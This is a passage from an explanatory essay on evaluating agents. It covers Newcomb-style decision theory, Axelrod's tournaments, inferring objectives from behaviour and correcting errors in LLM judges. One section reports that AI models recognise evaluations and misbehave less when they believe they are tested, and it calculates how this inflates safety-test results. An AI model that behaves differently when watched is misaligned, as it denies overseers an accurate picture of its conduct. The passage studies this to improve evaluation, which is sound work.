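One-boxers can answer that Blue knows his eye colour before he chooses, so he learns nothing new about the box by one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice is his evidence about the box. Erica similarly argues in Gallow's dialogue that she gives herself good opportunities by one-boxing. Chloe replies that Erica only gives herself evidence of good opportunities, since the predictor could have made all its predictions before the first round. *Riches and Rationality* ends with Chloe proposing that rational people stand out by the wealth they create over a long run rather than the wealth they have. Measuring created wealth is close to subtracting what would have happened anyway, as an evaluator does for a courier whose customers sometimes collect their own parcels.

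*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* also challenges the two-boxers. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something of his own accord, unaware that somebody would have made him do it if he had wavered. Philosophers often say he had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this description cannot also defend two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to get rich.

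### Games where the one-boxers' theory loses

If average winnings show which theory is right, evidential decision theory should not win less on average than causal decision theory in other cases. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) describes a case where it seems to. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins \$1 or loses \$2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins \$2 or loses \$1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the gambler will win it. Given either announcement, the Red Sox bet is better, since she wins \$2 rather than \$1 or loses \$1 rather than \$2. An evidential theorist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

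Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argued that the story is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of bets. The second objection is easier to see if the evaluator sorts the bets by announcement. Among gamblers who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox get \$1 more than those who back the Yankees. The same is true among gamblers who hear that they will lose.

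In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theorist pools all the trials and the causal theorist sorts them by the contents of the box, but in the baseball example they swap methods. *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz's commentary on a book by Ahmed, identifies the principle behind each side's choice. Ahmed counts two situations as the same if the choosers have the same information, while Schwarz counts them as the same if all the relevant facts outside the choosers' control are the same. Ahmed therefore holds the announcement fixed, because the gambler has heard it, but lets the contents of the opaque box vary, because the player hasn't seen them.

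Wells tried to construct a game that both sides would have to call fair. A coin toss decides whether a box contains a cheque for \$6,000 or a bill for \$4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay \$3,000 for it. On average, she gains \$1,000 if she takes it for free and loses \$2,000 if she pays. Wells then adds a predictor and a light. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected the player to take it for free, the light is on. If it holds the bill and the predictor expected her to pay, the light is off. In the other two cases, another coin toss decides whether the light is on. The player can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay \$2,000 to choose without looking.

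Suppose the predictor is perfect and the player looks. Her expected winnings, judged by what each choice would tell her about the box, are as follows:

| | Pay \$3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | \$3,000 | \$2,667 |
| Light off | −\$3,667 | −\$4,000 |

If the light is on and an evidential theorist pays for the box, then the predictor expected her to pay, and given that prediction the light is on only if the cheque is inside. So if she looks, she will always pay for the box, which loses \$2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays \$2,000 not to look, then takes the box free, and loses an average of \$1,000 a game. A causal theorist looks at the light but takes the box free regardless, and gains an average of \$1,000. A fair coin determined what was in the boxes for both theorists, so the boxes don't explain the difference.

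Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison is still unfair, because each player knows which theory she will follow later, so the two have different evidence when they decide whether to look. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that players in Newcomb's problem differ in the same way. A committed two-boxer believes her opaque box is empty, and a committed one-boxer believes hers is full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing also fails.

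Weatherson adds a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. The player sees how a fair coin lands and then announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon that has predicted her strategy tries to guess how the coin landed. After heads, "Up" is always better. After tails, evidential decision theory recommends "Down", which yields 44, over "Up", which yields 34. But a player who announces "Up" only after heads reveals how the coin landed, so the demon guesses right every time and she averages 42. A version of causal decision theory that Gallow defends recommends "Up" after tails too, so the demon can only guess at random and the player averages 127.

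Much of the 127 comes from a prize of 400, which she gets if she announces "Up" after heads and the demon guesses wrong. If the prize were below 60, the evidential theorist would have the higher average. Yet the prize is irrelevant after tails, the only point where the two theories differ. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot coherently use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. He doesn't claim that the game refutes their theory, since Gallow's theory does worse than theirs in Newcomb's problem.

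### Whether a neutral score is possible

A third theory makes it even harder to choose one way of counting. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, a player should choose as if she were determining what her decision procedure does everywhere it operates, including in the predictor's model of her. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor leaves the million only for people it expects to take just one box even when they can see into both. Functional theorists usually find the million and leave the \$1,000, while evidential and causal theorists usually find an empty box and take the \$1,000.

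Functional decision theorists have by far the best average if "standing in front of two transparent boxes" counts as a single situation. They do worst in each situation if seeing a million and seeing an empty box count as different ones, because they don't take the extra \$1,000. Schwarz compares the first way of counting to a dinner where the host serves causal theorists a five-star menu and evidential theorists rotten meat. Nobody would judge the guests' theories by how well they ate. Supporters of functional decision theory would reply that the host rewards people for their opinions, while the predictor responds only to what they would choose.

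Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his way of counting that doesn't already assume his theory, and says the others have none either. More evidence would not help, because all three sides already agree about what every player will win in every possible trial. They also agree about the objective, which is to get more money. A neutral evaluator works only from the facts and the agent's objectives, and so could not settle the dispute.

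The two sides agree about people who can act before the prediction. Schwarz, a two-boxer, says that anyone who could choose in advance whether to be a one-boxer should become one. An evaluator can therefore give an uncontroversial score to a machine that its owner will programme before the predictor examines it. The shopkeeper could face a similar case if a depot lent its fast vans to couriers it expected to use side roads. If she sets her courier's route before the depot allocates the vans, her choice affects which van she gets, and she should count that when comparing routes. If the van is already in the yard, she should compare routes with that van. The evaluator needs to ask her when she will decide and start the trials at that point. For a player who already has the boxes in front of her, the evaluator can report both averages, but choosing between them means taking a side in decision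 theory.

### Other players

Newcomb's predictor is unusual, but ordinary opponents and partners also respond to what a system does. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed how much this matters with two computer tournaments, reported in 1980. Entrants submitted programs to play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

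In Axelrod's first tournament, 14 entries and a program that chose at random played matches of 200 rounds. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won with an average of about 504 points a match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, and Tit for Tat won again. It never scored more than its partner in any match, so an evaluator who counted matches won would have ranked it near the bottom.

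The averages depended on who entered. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Somebody entered it in the second, and it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its patience. A simple example shows why the field matters so much. These are the scores over 200 rounds:

| | Against Tit for Tat | Against a player who always cooperates | Against a player who always defects |
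|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| Always defect | 204 | 1,000 | 200 |

In a field of Tit for Tat players and unconditional cooperators, Tit for Tat has a higher average than constant defection if fewer than about half the players are unconditional cooperators. Otherwise, constant defection has the higher average. Axelrod tested how much his result depended on the field by constructing six hypothetical versions of the second tournament, each giving much more weight to one type of entrant. Tit for Tat won five of them and came second in the sixth. This is good evidence that Tit for Tat does well in fields made up of the same kinds of program, but not that it does well in other fields.

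Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, build this dependence into a definition. They extend the universal intelligence measure so that a system's score is its expected performance across environments, the positions it might occupy in each, and line-ups of other players. An evaluator must supply weights for all three. Clever players make a game easier as team-mates and harder as opponents, so a line-up can have opposite effects in different games.

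One of the games they analyse is matching pennies, where two players each show a coin. The matcher wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the matcher shows heads first and then repeats whatever her opponent showed last. Against someone who always shows tails, she loses once and then wins every round, so over 100 rounds she averages 0.98. Against someone who alternates, starting with tails, she loses every round and averages −1. She follows the same policy in both cases, and both opponents use simple strategies.

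An evaluator who doesn't know which partners a system will meet can test it with many kinds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that did this for programs built on language models, in simulated social situations such as haggling, organising workers and agreeing on a pub. Copies of the program under test made up most of the group in "resident" scenarios and a minority in "visitor" scenarios, where most players used another strategy. Using both kinds of scenario would expose a constant defector, which in the earlier table scores 1,000 points a match as a lone visitor among cooperators but only 200 among copies of itself.

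The background players included naive altruists, stubborn players and ones who cooperated only if others did. Entrants knew the rules, but the final scenarios were new to them, so they could not tailor a program to particular partners. Entrants submitted only the code around a language model, which stopped richer teams from winning with a better model. Some programs did moderately well at negotiation but did poorly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

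The designers of such a contest still choose the partners, and hiding them from entrants does not make them typical of the partners anyone will meet later. The five best programs also played one another to decide the winner, so who won depended on which programs reached the final, much as the result of Axelrod's contest depended on who entered. The contest scored how much the group cooperated, which is a sensible standard for someone who wants cooperation, but a shopkeeper who sends a program to haggle with suppliers may only want a low price.

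If she knows which suppliers the program will haggle with, the evaluator can weight them by how often she deals with each, as it weights clear and jammed days. If she doesn't know, a table of scores against each kind of supplier is more useful than one average. Suppliers may also change their behaviour after dealing with the program a few times, which would make even an accurate table out of date.

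### Trials that affect one another

A supplier who remembers last week's haggling also breaks the rule that one trial should not influence the next. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define a test as a finite number of episodes, each independent of the ones before it. They add that if the system and the environment are both deterministic, the evaluator shouldn't repeat an episode, since the result would be the same.

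Philosophers have to make the same assumption about Newcomb's problem. Wells stipulates that his players forget every earlier round and always believe they are making a single decision. Without this condition, the repeated game could differ from the single one. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe points out that if one-boxing in the first round causes the predictor to expect one-boxing in the second, she would one-box too, giving up \$1,000 for a good reputation. A long run of such rounds would therefore show nothing about what to do in a game she plays once.

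In practice, evaluators can rarely erase a courier's memory between trials, and trying may be a mistake. How much a courier should be able to learn during a trial depends on how long the shopkeeper wants to hire him. If she wants someone for three months, each trial should last three months. If she needs someone for one morning, the evaluator should score each courier's first morning only, which requires many new couriers.

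Trials can also be related when the system remembers nothing. Roadworks last for weeks, so a jam today makes a jam tomorrow more likely. Suppose the correlation between scores on consecutive days is $\rho$, and the correlation between days further apart fades as $\rho^2, \rho^3$ and so on. Then $n$ days are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.8$, a hundred consecutive days are worth about 11. The standard error of courier A's average is then about 1.2 instead of 0.4, which is larger than his lead of 1 point over courier B. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by spreading the hundred days over several years. If the shopkeeper can't wait that long, it should at least report the larger error.

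The system may permanently change the environment. One van on the side roads disturbs nobody, but if fifty shops read the evaluator's report and send their vans the same way, the side roads jam too. The original trials were all accurate, but they took place in a town with only one such van. An evaluator could check for this effect by testing fifty vans together, so that each trial covers a whole town's morning instead of a single delivery. This takes far more resources, and may only be practical in a simulator.

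### Decisions that occur once

Some decisions never recur, or recur only under a loose description. On the morning when courier A ignored a bad forecast, took the motorway and found it clear, an evaluator could place his delivery among several sets of similar trials:

| What every trial has in common | A's average score |
|---|---|
| He takes the motorway | 8 |
| He takes the motorway after a bad forecast | 1 |
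| He takes the motorway after a bad forecast and finds it clear | 10 |

Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. All three averages are correct. The first is useful to someone who wants to hire A for a year, the second to someone judging A's choice, and the third to someone who only wants to know what that morning's parcel was worth. The evaluator can choose among them by asking what the agent will use the score for.

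A decision with no useful precedent can't be scored by averaging over past trials. If a shopkeeper must decide whether to sell her shop to the only buyer who will ever make an offer, there may be no records of similar trials. Erica would tell her to imagine making the decision over and over. By the law of large numbers, the average outcome of each option would then be nearly certain, and she could compare the two averages. Erica argues that whatever is rational to do once is rational to do repeatedly, so a choice that leaves someone poorer over the long run can't be rational even once.

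The imaginary run makes the choice easier to think about, but adds no information about the probabilities. As with a simulated road, more runs cannot correct an error in the model. If the shopkeeper believes that the street has a 90% chance of losing its market, the street will lose it in about 900,000 of a million imagined or simulated futures, whether or not 90% is right.

An evaluator can check the model even if no decision ever recurs. Weather forecasters never see the same day twice, but it should rain on about 90% of the days when they give a 90% chance of rain. Similarly, an evaluator could collect a thousand one-off predictions from the same forecaster or simulator and see how often the predictions at each level of confidence came true. This tests the source of the probabilities rather than the decision. A good record on streets and markets would be reasonable evidence about the shopkeeper's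 street, but weak evidence about something very different, such as a war.

### Systems that recognise a test

Even after settling all these questions, an evaluator may still be scoring the wrong situation, because a system can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the official test would have kept producing the same clean result. Researchers found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

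AI models can recognise tests without being designed to. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made models take fewer covert actions. Later that month Anthropic reported that some kinds of bad behaviour became more common in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when researchers suppressed internal activity connected with recognising tests. By June 2026 METR was reporting considerable evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol.

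The effect on an average is easy to calculate under a simple assumption. Suppose a system recognises a share $r$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise misbehaves at the same rate $m$ as in ordinary use. The evaluator will then observe a rate of

$$(1-r)\,m.$$

If $m$ is 10% and the system recognises 20.6% of its tests, the evaluator sees misbehaviour in 7.9% of trials, which is a modest error. If the system recognises 95%, the figure falls to 0.5%. The 300-trial safety test also becomes much weaker. A system that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure if it recognises none of them as tests, but an 86% chance if it recognises 95% of them.

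These calculations need the true value of $r$, which evaluators can only estimate. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so counting mentions can underestimate $r$. Recognition is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. Comparing runs with and without such mentions won't show whether recognition changed the model's behaviour, because the obvious tests may also be the ones most likely to elicit misbehaviour. Experiments give better evidence if they change the model's belief about whether it is being tested but keep the task the same, as the 2025 experiments tried to do.

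The problem disappears if a test and ordinary work supply the same observations with the same probabilities. A policy picks actions from what the system has observed, so the system must then behave the same way in both. The consultant can come close to this by hiding test parcels among the shopkeeper's real ones. An evaluator of an AI model could similarly replay real tasks, or score a random sample of the model's work for users. Sampling real work removes the difference altogether, because the trials are then ordinary use. But any harm the evaluator finds has already happened to somebody, so this method suits failures like late parcels better than failures that must not happen even once.

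## Whether the evaluator has the right objectives and applies them correctly

Even a random sample of ordinary work can produce the wrong ranking if the evaluator scores it by the wrong standard. Suppose the shopkeeper values an evening delivery at 9, but the consultant misheard her and wrote down 7. Over a thousand days, courier A's average settles near 8 and courier B's stays at 7, so the consultant confidently recommends A. By the shopkeeper's values, B is better, 9 to 8. More trials cannot reveal the mistake, because the consultant scores every evening delivery as a 7.

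### What her choices leave open

The consultant could try to infer her objectives from what she does. AI researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under that reward.

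The set is large even without such degenerate rewards. Suppose the shopkeeper chooses the road herself. She always picks the motorway after a good forecast, when the chance of a jam is 2.5%, and the side roads after a bad one, when it is 90%. Let a noon delivery be worth 10, no delivery 0 and an evening delivery $e$. Her choices are optimal if

$$0.975 \times 10 \ge e \ge 0.1 \times 10,$$

so $e$ could be anything from 1 to 9.75. Since A and B tie when $e$ is 8, years of watching her would not show which of them serves her better.

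Early methods narrowed the set by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If the margin is her lead over the next-best policy, this rule gives $e = 8$, which makes A and B tie. But nothing she did favors 8 over the other values in the set. Watching her in more varied conditions would help more. For example, if she switched to the side roads whenever the chance of a jam passed 30%, $e$ would have to be 7.

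That inference assumes that the consultant knows her beliefs. If she always hires B, she may value an evening delivery at 9, or she may value it at 7 and wrongly think that the motorway jams on 40% of days. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every system can be interpreted in at least one way, possibly trivial, as pursuing some goal with some beliefs. Usually there are many such interpretations, even for an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible input. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly studies how far an agent's behaviour leaves its model of the world undetermined.

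Some ambiguity remains even if the consultant knows her beliefs and how she turns rewards into choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, under a standard model of slightly random choice, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state. If $r$ explains the behaviour, so does

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s),$$

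where $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ discounts later rewards. Along an endless sequence the added terms cancel, except for the first, which is the same for every policy from that start. The ranking of policies is therefore safe in the town where the consultant watched her. In a town with different roads, the expectation in the formula is wrong, the terms no longer cancel, and $r'$ can rank policies differently from $r$.

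### Separating wants from mistakes

People make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) represents how well a person pursues a reward by a *planner*, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

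Two explanations of the shopkeeper's choice of road show the difficulty:

| Her planner | Noon, evening, no delivery | Good forecast | Bad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the road with the highest expected score | 10, 7, 0 | motorway (9.75 against 7) | side roads (7 against 1) |
| Picks the road with the lowest expected score | −10, −7, 0 | motorway (−9.75 against −7) | side roads (−7 against −1) |

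Both rows are consistent with everything she does. A consultant who believed the second row would rank the courier who follows forecasts last, with an average of −9.2, and recommend a courier who never delivered anything.

The second row looks absurd, and the natural response is to prefer the simpler explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong show why this doesn't work. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Any pair that fits must generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But three degenerate pairs need only the policy and a few extra lines of code:

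- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces this policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes whatever pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- the same pair with both parts reversed.

All three are therefore close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation also adds very little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite.

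The proof assumes a programming language that can express these few operations briefly. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could be the shortest, much as a contrived reference machine can put any policy near the top of the universal intelligence measure. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

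They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes because they share many of these assumptions. The consultant still needs such assumptions when asking the shopkeeper, because her answers are also behaviour. The consultant must assume that she understands the question and tries to answer it truthfully, which is a mild assumption about a shopkeeper but a much stronger one about someone with a reason to mislead.

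### Inferring a goal from a path

With enough assumptions, inference from behaviour can work well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, inferred goals from the path of a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle can move in four directions. For each balloon, they calculate which moves are best for reaching it, and assume that the triangle makes a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move otherwise. They don't know $\epsilon$, so they average over all its values from 0 to 1. If every step has exactly one best move, and $k$ of $T$ moves are best for balloon $u$, the probability of the path is

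$$P(\text{path} \mid u) = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-k}.$$

Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a probability for each goal. If all ten moves are best for the red balloon and only five of them are best for the blue one, the path favours red by about 61,000 to 1.

The method works because the observer already knows the map, has a list of only four possible goals, gives each a prior probability, and assumes a particular pattern of errors. If the shopkeeper's two roads replace the four moves, the factor of 1/3 becomes 1, because there is only one wrong choice at each step. The formula then gives the same probability to someone who always makes the best choice for a goal and someone who always makes the worst. If the list of goals contained both rows of the earlier table, the evaluator could choose between them only by assuming that the shopkeeper is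 right more often than wrong.

A false assumption about how a person makes choices may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of choice is wrong, its method still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own.

### Objectives that are vague or change

The shopkeeper may be able to give only a range for the value of an evening delivery. If the range is 6 to 7.5, A beats B throughout it, and the evaluator can report that A is better. If the range is 7 to 9, her objectives don't determine which is better, and an evaluator that used the midpoint without saying so would be adding its own opinion. Her answers may also depend on how the evaluator asks. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1983 study in which the order of questions changed people's assessments of their own values.

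Objectives can also change during a trial. Suppose an evening delivery is worth 7 to her for the first 50 days and 9 for the next 50. The evaluator has three versions to choose from:

| Version of her objectives | A's expected average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| As they stood at the start | 8 | 7 |
| As they stood on each day | 8 | 8 |
| As they stood at the end | 8 | 9 |

Sometimes her objectives only appear to change. If evenings became more valuable because she started opening late, she may always have held the rule "9 if I am open in the evening, 7 if not". The opening hours then belong in the state, and one fixed $U$ covers all 100 days. If she really changed her mind, the right version depends on the purpose of the score. The evaluator should use what she wanted on each day to judge how well past deliveries served her, and what she wants now to help her hire a courier for next year.

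The choice matters most when the system causes the change. If B talks her into valuing evening deliveries more, scoring by her final objectives rewards him for persuading her. Scoring by her original objectives removes that reward, but it also ignores anything true and useful he told her. The switching model that Orseau and colleagues use can allow the goal to change partway through a path, but it doesn't determine which goal should count. A reasonable default is to use the objectives she held before the trial, together with any rule she gave for revising them. For example, she might accept changes that follow from accurate information and reject those that follow from flattery. The evaluator needs this rule in advance, because a pitch that changes her objectives may also lead her to approve of the pitch.

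### Several agents

Suppose the shopkeeper shares a courier with a florist, who values a noon delivery at 5, an evening delivery at 4.5 and no delivery at 0. Multiplying all of the florist's scores by 10 changes nothing about what he prefers, but it changes the total:

| | Courier A | Courier B |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 8 | 7 |
| Florist, scale from 0 to 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 12 | 11.5 |
| Florist, scale from 0 to 50 | 40 | 45 |
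| Sum with the second scale | 48 | 52 |

The florist ranks B first on both scales, yet the sum is higher for A on one scale and for B on the other. One remedy is to keep only each person's ranking. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) standardises utilities this way, for example as percentiles, so rescaling has no effect. But percentiles discard the strength of each preference, which is needed to take an average.

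The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that adding is hard to avoid. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then have the form

$$W = c + \sum_i w_i U_i.$$

The argument starts from the third assumption, which makes $W$ depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group's. With a biased coin, the same holds for weighted averages, so $W$ must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever everyone prefers, the weights can be chosen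 to be non-negative and not all zero.

The theorem does not supply the weights. On the florist's first scale, A has the higher total if his weight is less than twice hers, and a neutral evaluator cannot tell from their preferences whether it should be. Critics also reject the assumption that a group should follow expected utility theory. Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that when only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them. The two procedures come out equally good in a sum with equal weights. Harsanyi also assumes that everyone has the same probabilities, but the florist may expect more jams than the shopkeeper does.

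Another problem arises if a system's actions affect how many people will exist. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a few plausible conditions together. One proof starts with a million people who all have a welfare of 100. The first step raises each of them to 101 and adds a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. Nobody is worse off and the new lives are good, so the result should be no worse. The second step gives everyone 2. If the added group is large enough, the gain in equality and in the welfare of the many should make this at least as good. The third step raises everyone to 3, which is plainly better. An enormous population at 3 is therefore better than a million people at 100. But many people also believe that some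 population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of barely tolerable ones, however large.

Eckersley's preferred response is to let the ranking be uncertain, either by leaving some pairs unranked or by giving each ordering a probability. He proves that at least two steps of such a cycle must be uncertain, because if only one is left unranked, the other steps still link its two ends and imply a ranking between them. Uncertainty is harder for a machine that must choose between two unranked options than for an evaluator, which can report that the agents' objectives do not rank the two systems. The population is fixed for the shopkeeper and the florist, so only the problem of weights arises.

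### A judge that makes mistakes

An evaluator with perfect objectives can still misapply them. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good runs, but also 20% of bad ones, and that 80% of a system's runs are good. The share that the judge passes is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

After a million trials the judge will report almost exactly 76%, with a tiny standard error, and the error of four points will remain.

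The correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good runs, $p$ the share that the judge passes, $q_1$ the probability that it passes a good run and $q_0$ the probability that it fails a bad one. Then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Here $\theta = (0.76 - 0.2)/0.7 = 0.8$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply this formula to language models that grade other models.

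The correction needs the judge's error rates, which evaluators estimate from a calibration set of runs that people have also labelled. With 50 good and 50 bad runs, the estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$ would leave a standard error of about 5 points in $\theta$ even after unlimited trials, which is larger than the bias the correction removes. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,600 labelled runs. The correction's denominator also matters, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If a judge passes 60% of good runs and 50% of bad ones, the denominator is 0.1, and a 1-point error in $p$ becomes a 10-point error in $\theta$.

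The judge ranks systems correctly if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. For example, true rates of 80% and 60% might appear as 76% and 62%. But suppose a second system explains its failures so persuasively that the judge passes 40% of its bad runs and 95% of its good ones. If its true rate is 70%, it scores 78.5% and ranks above the system with a true rate of 80%, which scores 76%. Reusing one calibration set for both systems would not fix this. An alternative, PPI++, calibrates the judge on the system being tested, but this requires new human labels for each system.

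*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to decide whether 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On labelled pairs, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The calibration set included no pairs from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on such pairs, an assumption it calls plausible but untested.

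### Evidence on automated judges

Giving each judge a narrower job can reduce errors. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the data company Snowflake, built separate AI judges to assess things such as the quality of a system's plan, whether the system followed it and how it used its tools. They tested the judges on 59 recorded runs in which people had marked 281 errors. Together, the judges caught 95% of these errors, compared with about 55% for a single general judge.

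The first figure counts an error as caught if any relevant judge found it, and a judge that flagged everything would catch 100%. The results for four of the judges give a fuller picture:

| Judge | Marked errors caught | Flags that matched a marked error | Agreement with human scores | Consistency between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 97% | 88% | 73% | 0.88 |
| Execution efficiency | 93% | 76% | 36% | 0.93 |
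| Plan adherence | 89% | 52% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Plan quality | 71% | 37% | 70% | 0.63 |

(Agreement is on a three-level scale. Consistency is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated ratings always match and about 0 when they match only by chance.) Jia and colleagues found that people had overlooked some real errors, so the third column probably understates how many of the flags were correct. The efficiency judge was the most consistent but agreed with people the least, so having it rate each run a hundred times would not bring its scores closer to theirs.

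If another AI judge replaces the human checkers, its judgments need checking too. People who checked the tool-calling judge credited it with catching 96.9% of the marked errors, while an AI "meta-judge" put the figure for the same prompts at 78.6%.

Other researchers accept an imperfect judge and control how often its mistakes cause false alarms. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from any automated verifier that scores a run after each step. Let $S_1, \dots, S_t$ be the scores so far. Their method tracks the ratio

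$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_{\text{succeed}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)},$$

which is large when the scores look more like those of failing runs. Checking an ordinary statistical test after every step would give chance many opportunities to raise an alarm. The ratio avoids this because it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the run is going to succeed, the expected value of $M_t$ stays at 1, and a result that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20.

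Nobody knows the two distributions exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from labelled runs and set the alarm threshold using other successful runs. For a false alarm rate of 10%, their settings require at least 49 successful runs to set the threshold, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm. On the HotpotQA question set, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, the method stopped 31% of successful runs and caught 78% of failing ones. Using the verifier's raw scores instead caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones and the labels are correct.

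Sometimes nobody can label decisions as correct or wrong. If a program changes a website to attract more users, the evaluator sees noisy measurements and never learns for certain whether a given change helped. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) replace each label with two running bets, one against the claim that the decision was correct and one against the claim that it was wrong. They then consider every way of labelling the series of decisions. For 90% confidence, they discard any labelling against which the combined bets have multiplied their stake by 10, and report the range of scores among the rest.

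Cho and colleagues tried this on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a software library. When a change had to save at least 5% of running time to count as correct, the estimated share of correct changes was at least about 15% for Opus and at most 11% for Haiku. These bounds hold on average and are not confidence limits, so the gap between them is only suggestive. The method also evaluates the decisions in a recorded run, so it doesn't show how either model would do in another run. Cho and colleagues describe the comparison as a case study, not a rigorous evaluation.

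Evaluating a system without labels still requires objectives, because the user has to decide what counts as correct. The confidence ranges apply to each speed threshold separately, so the 90% guarantee would no longer hold if an evaluator looked at all the ranges and reported the most flattering one.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

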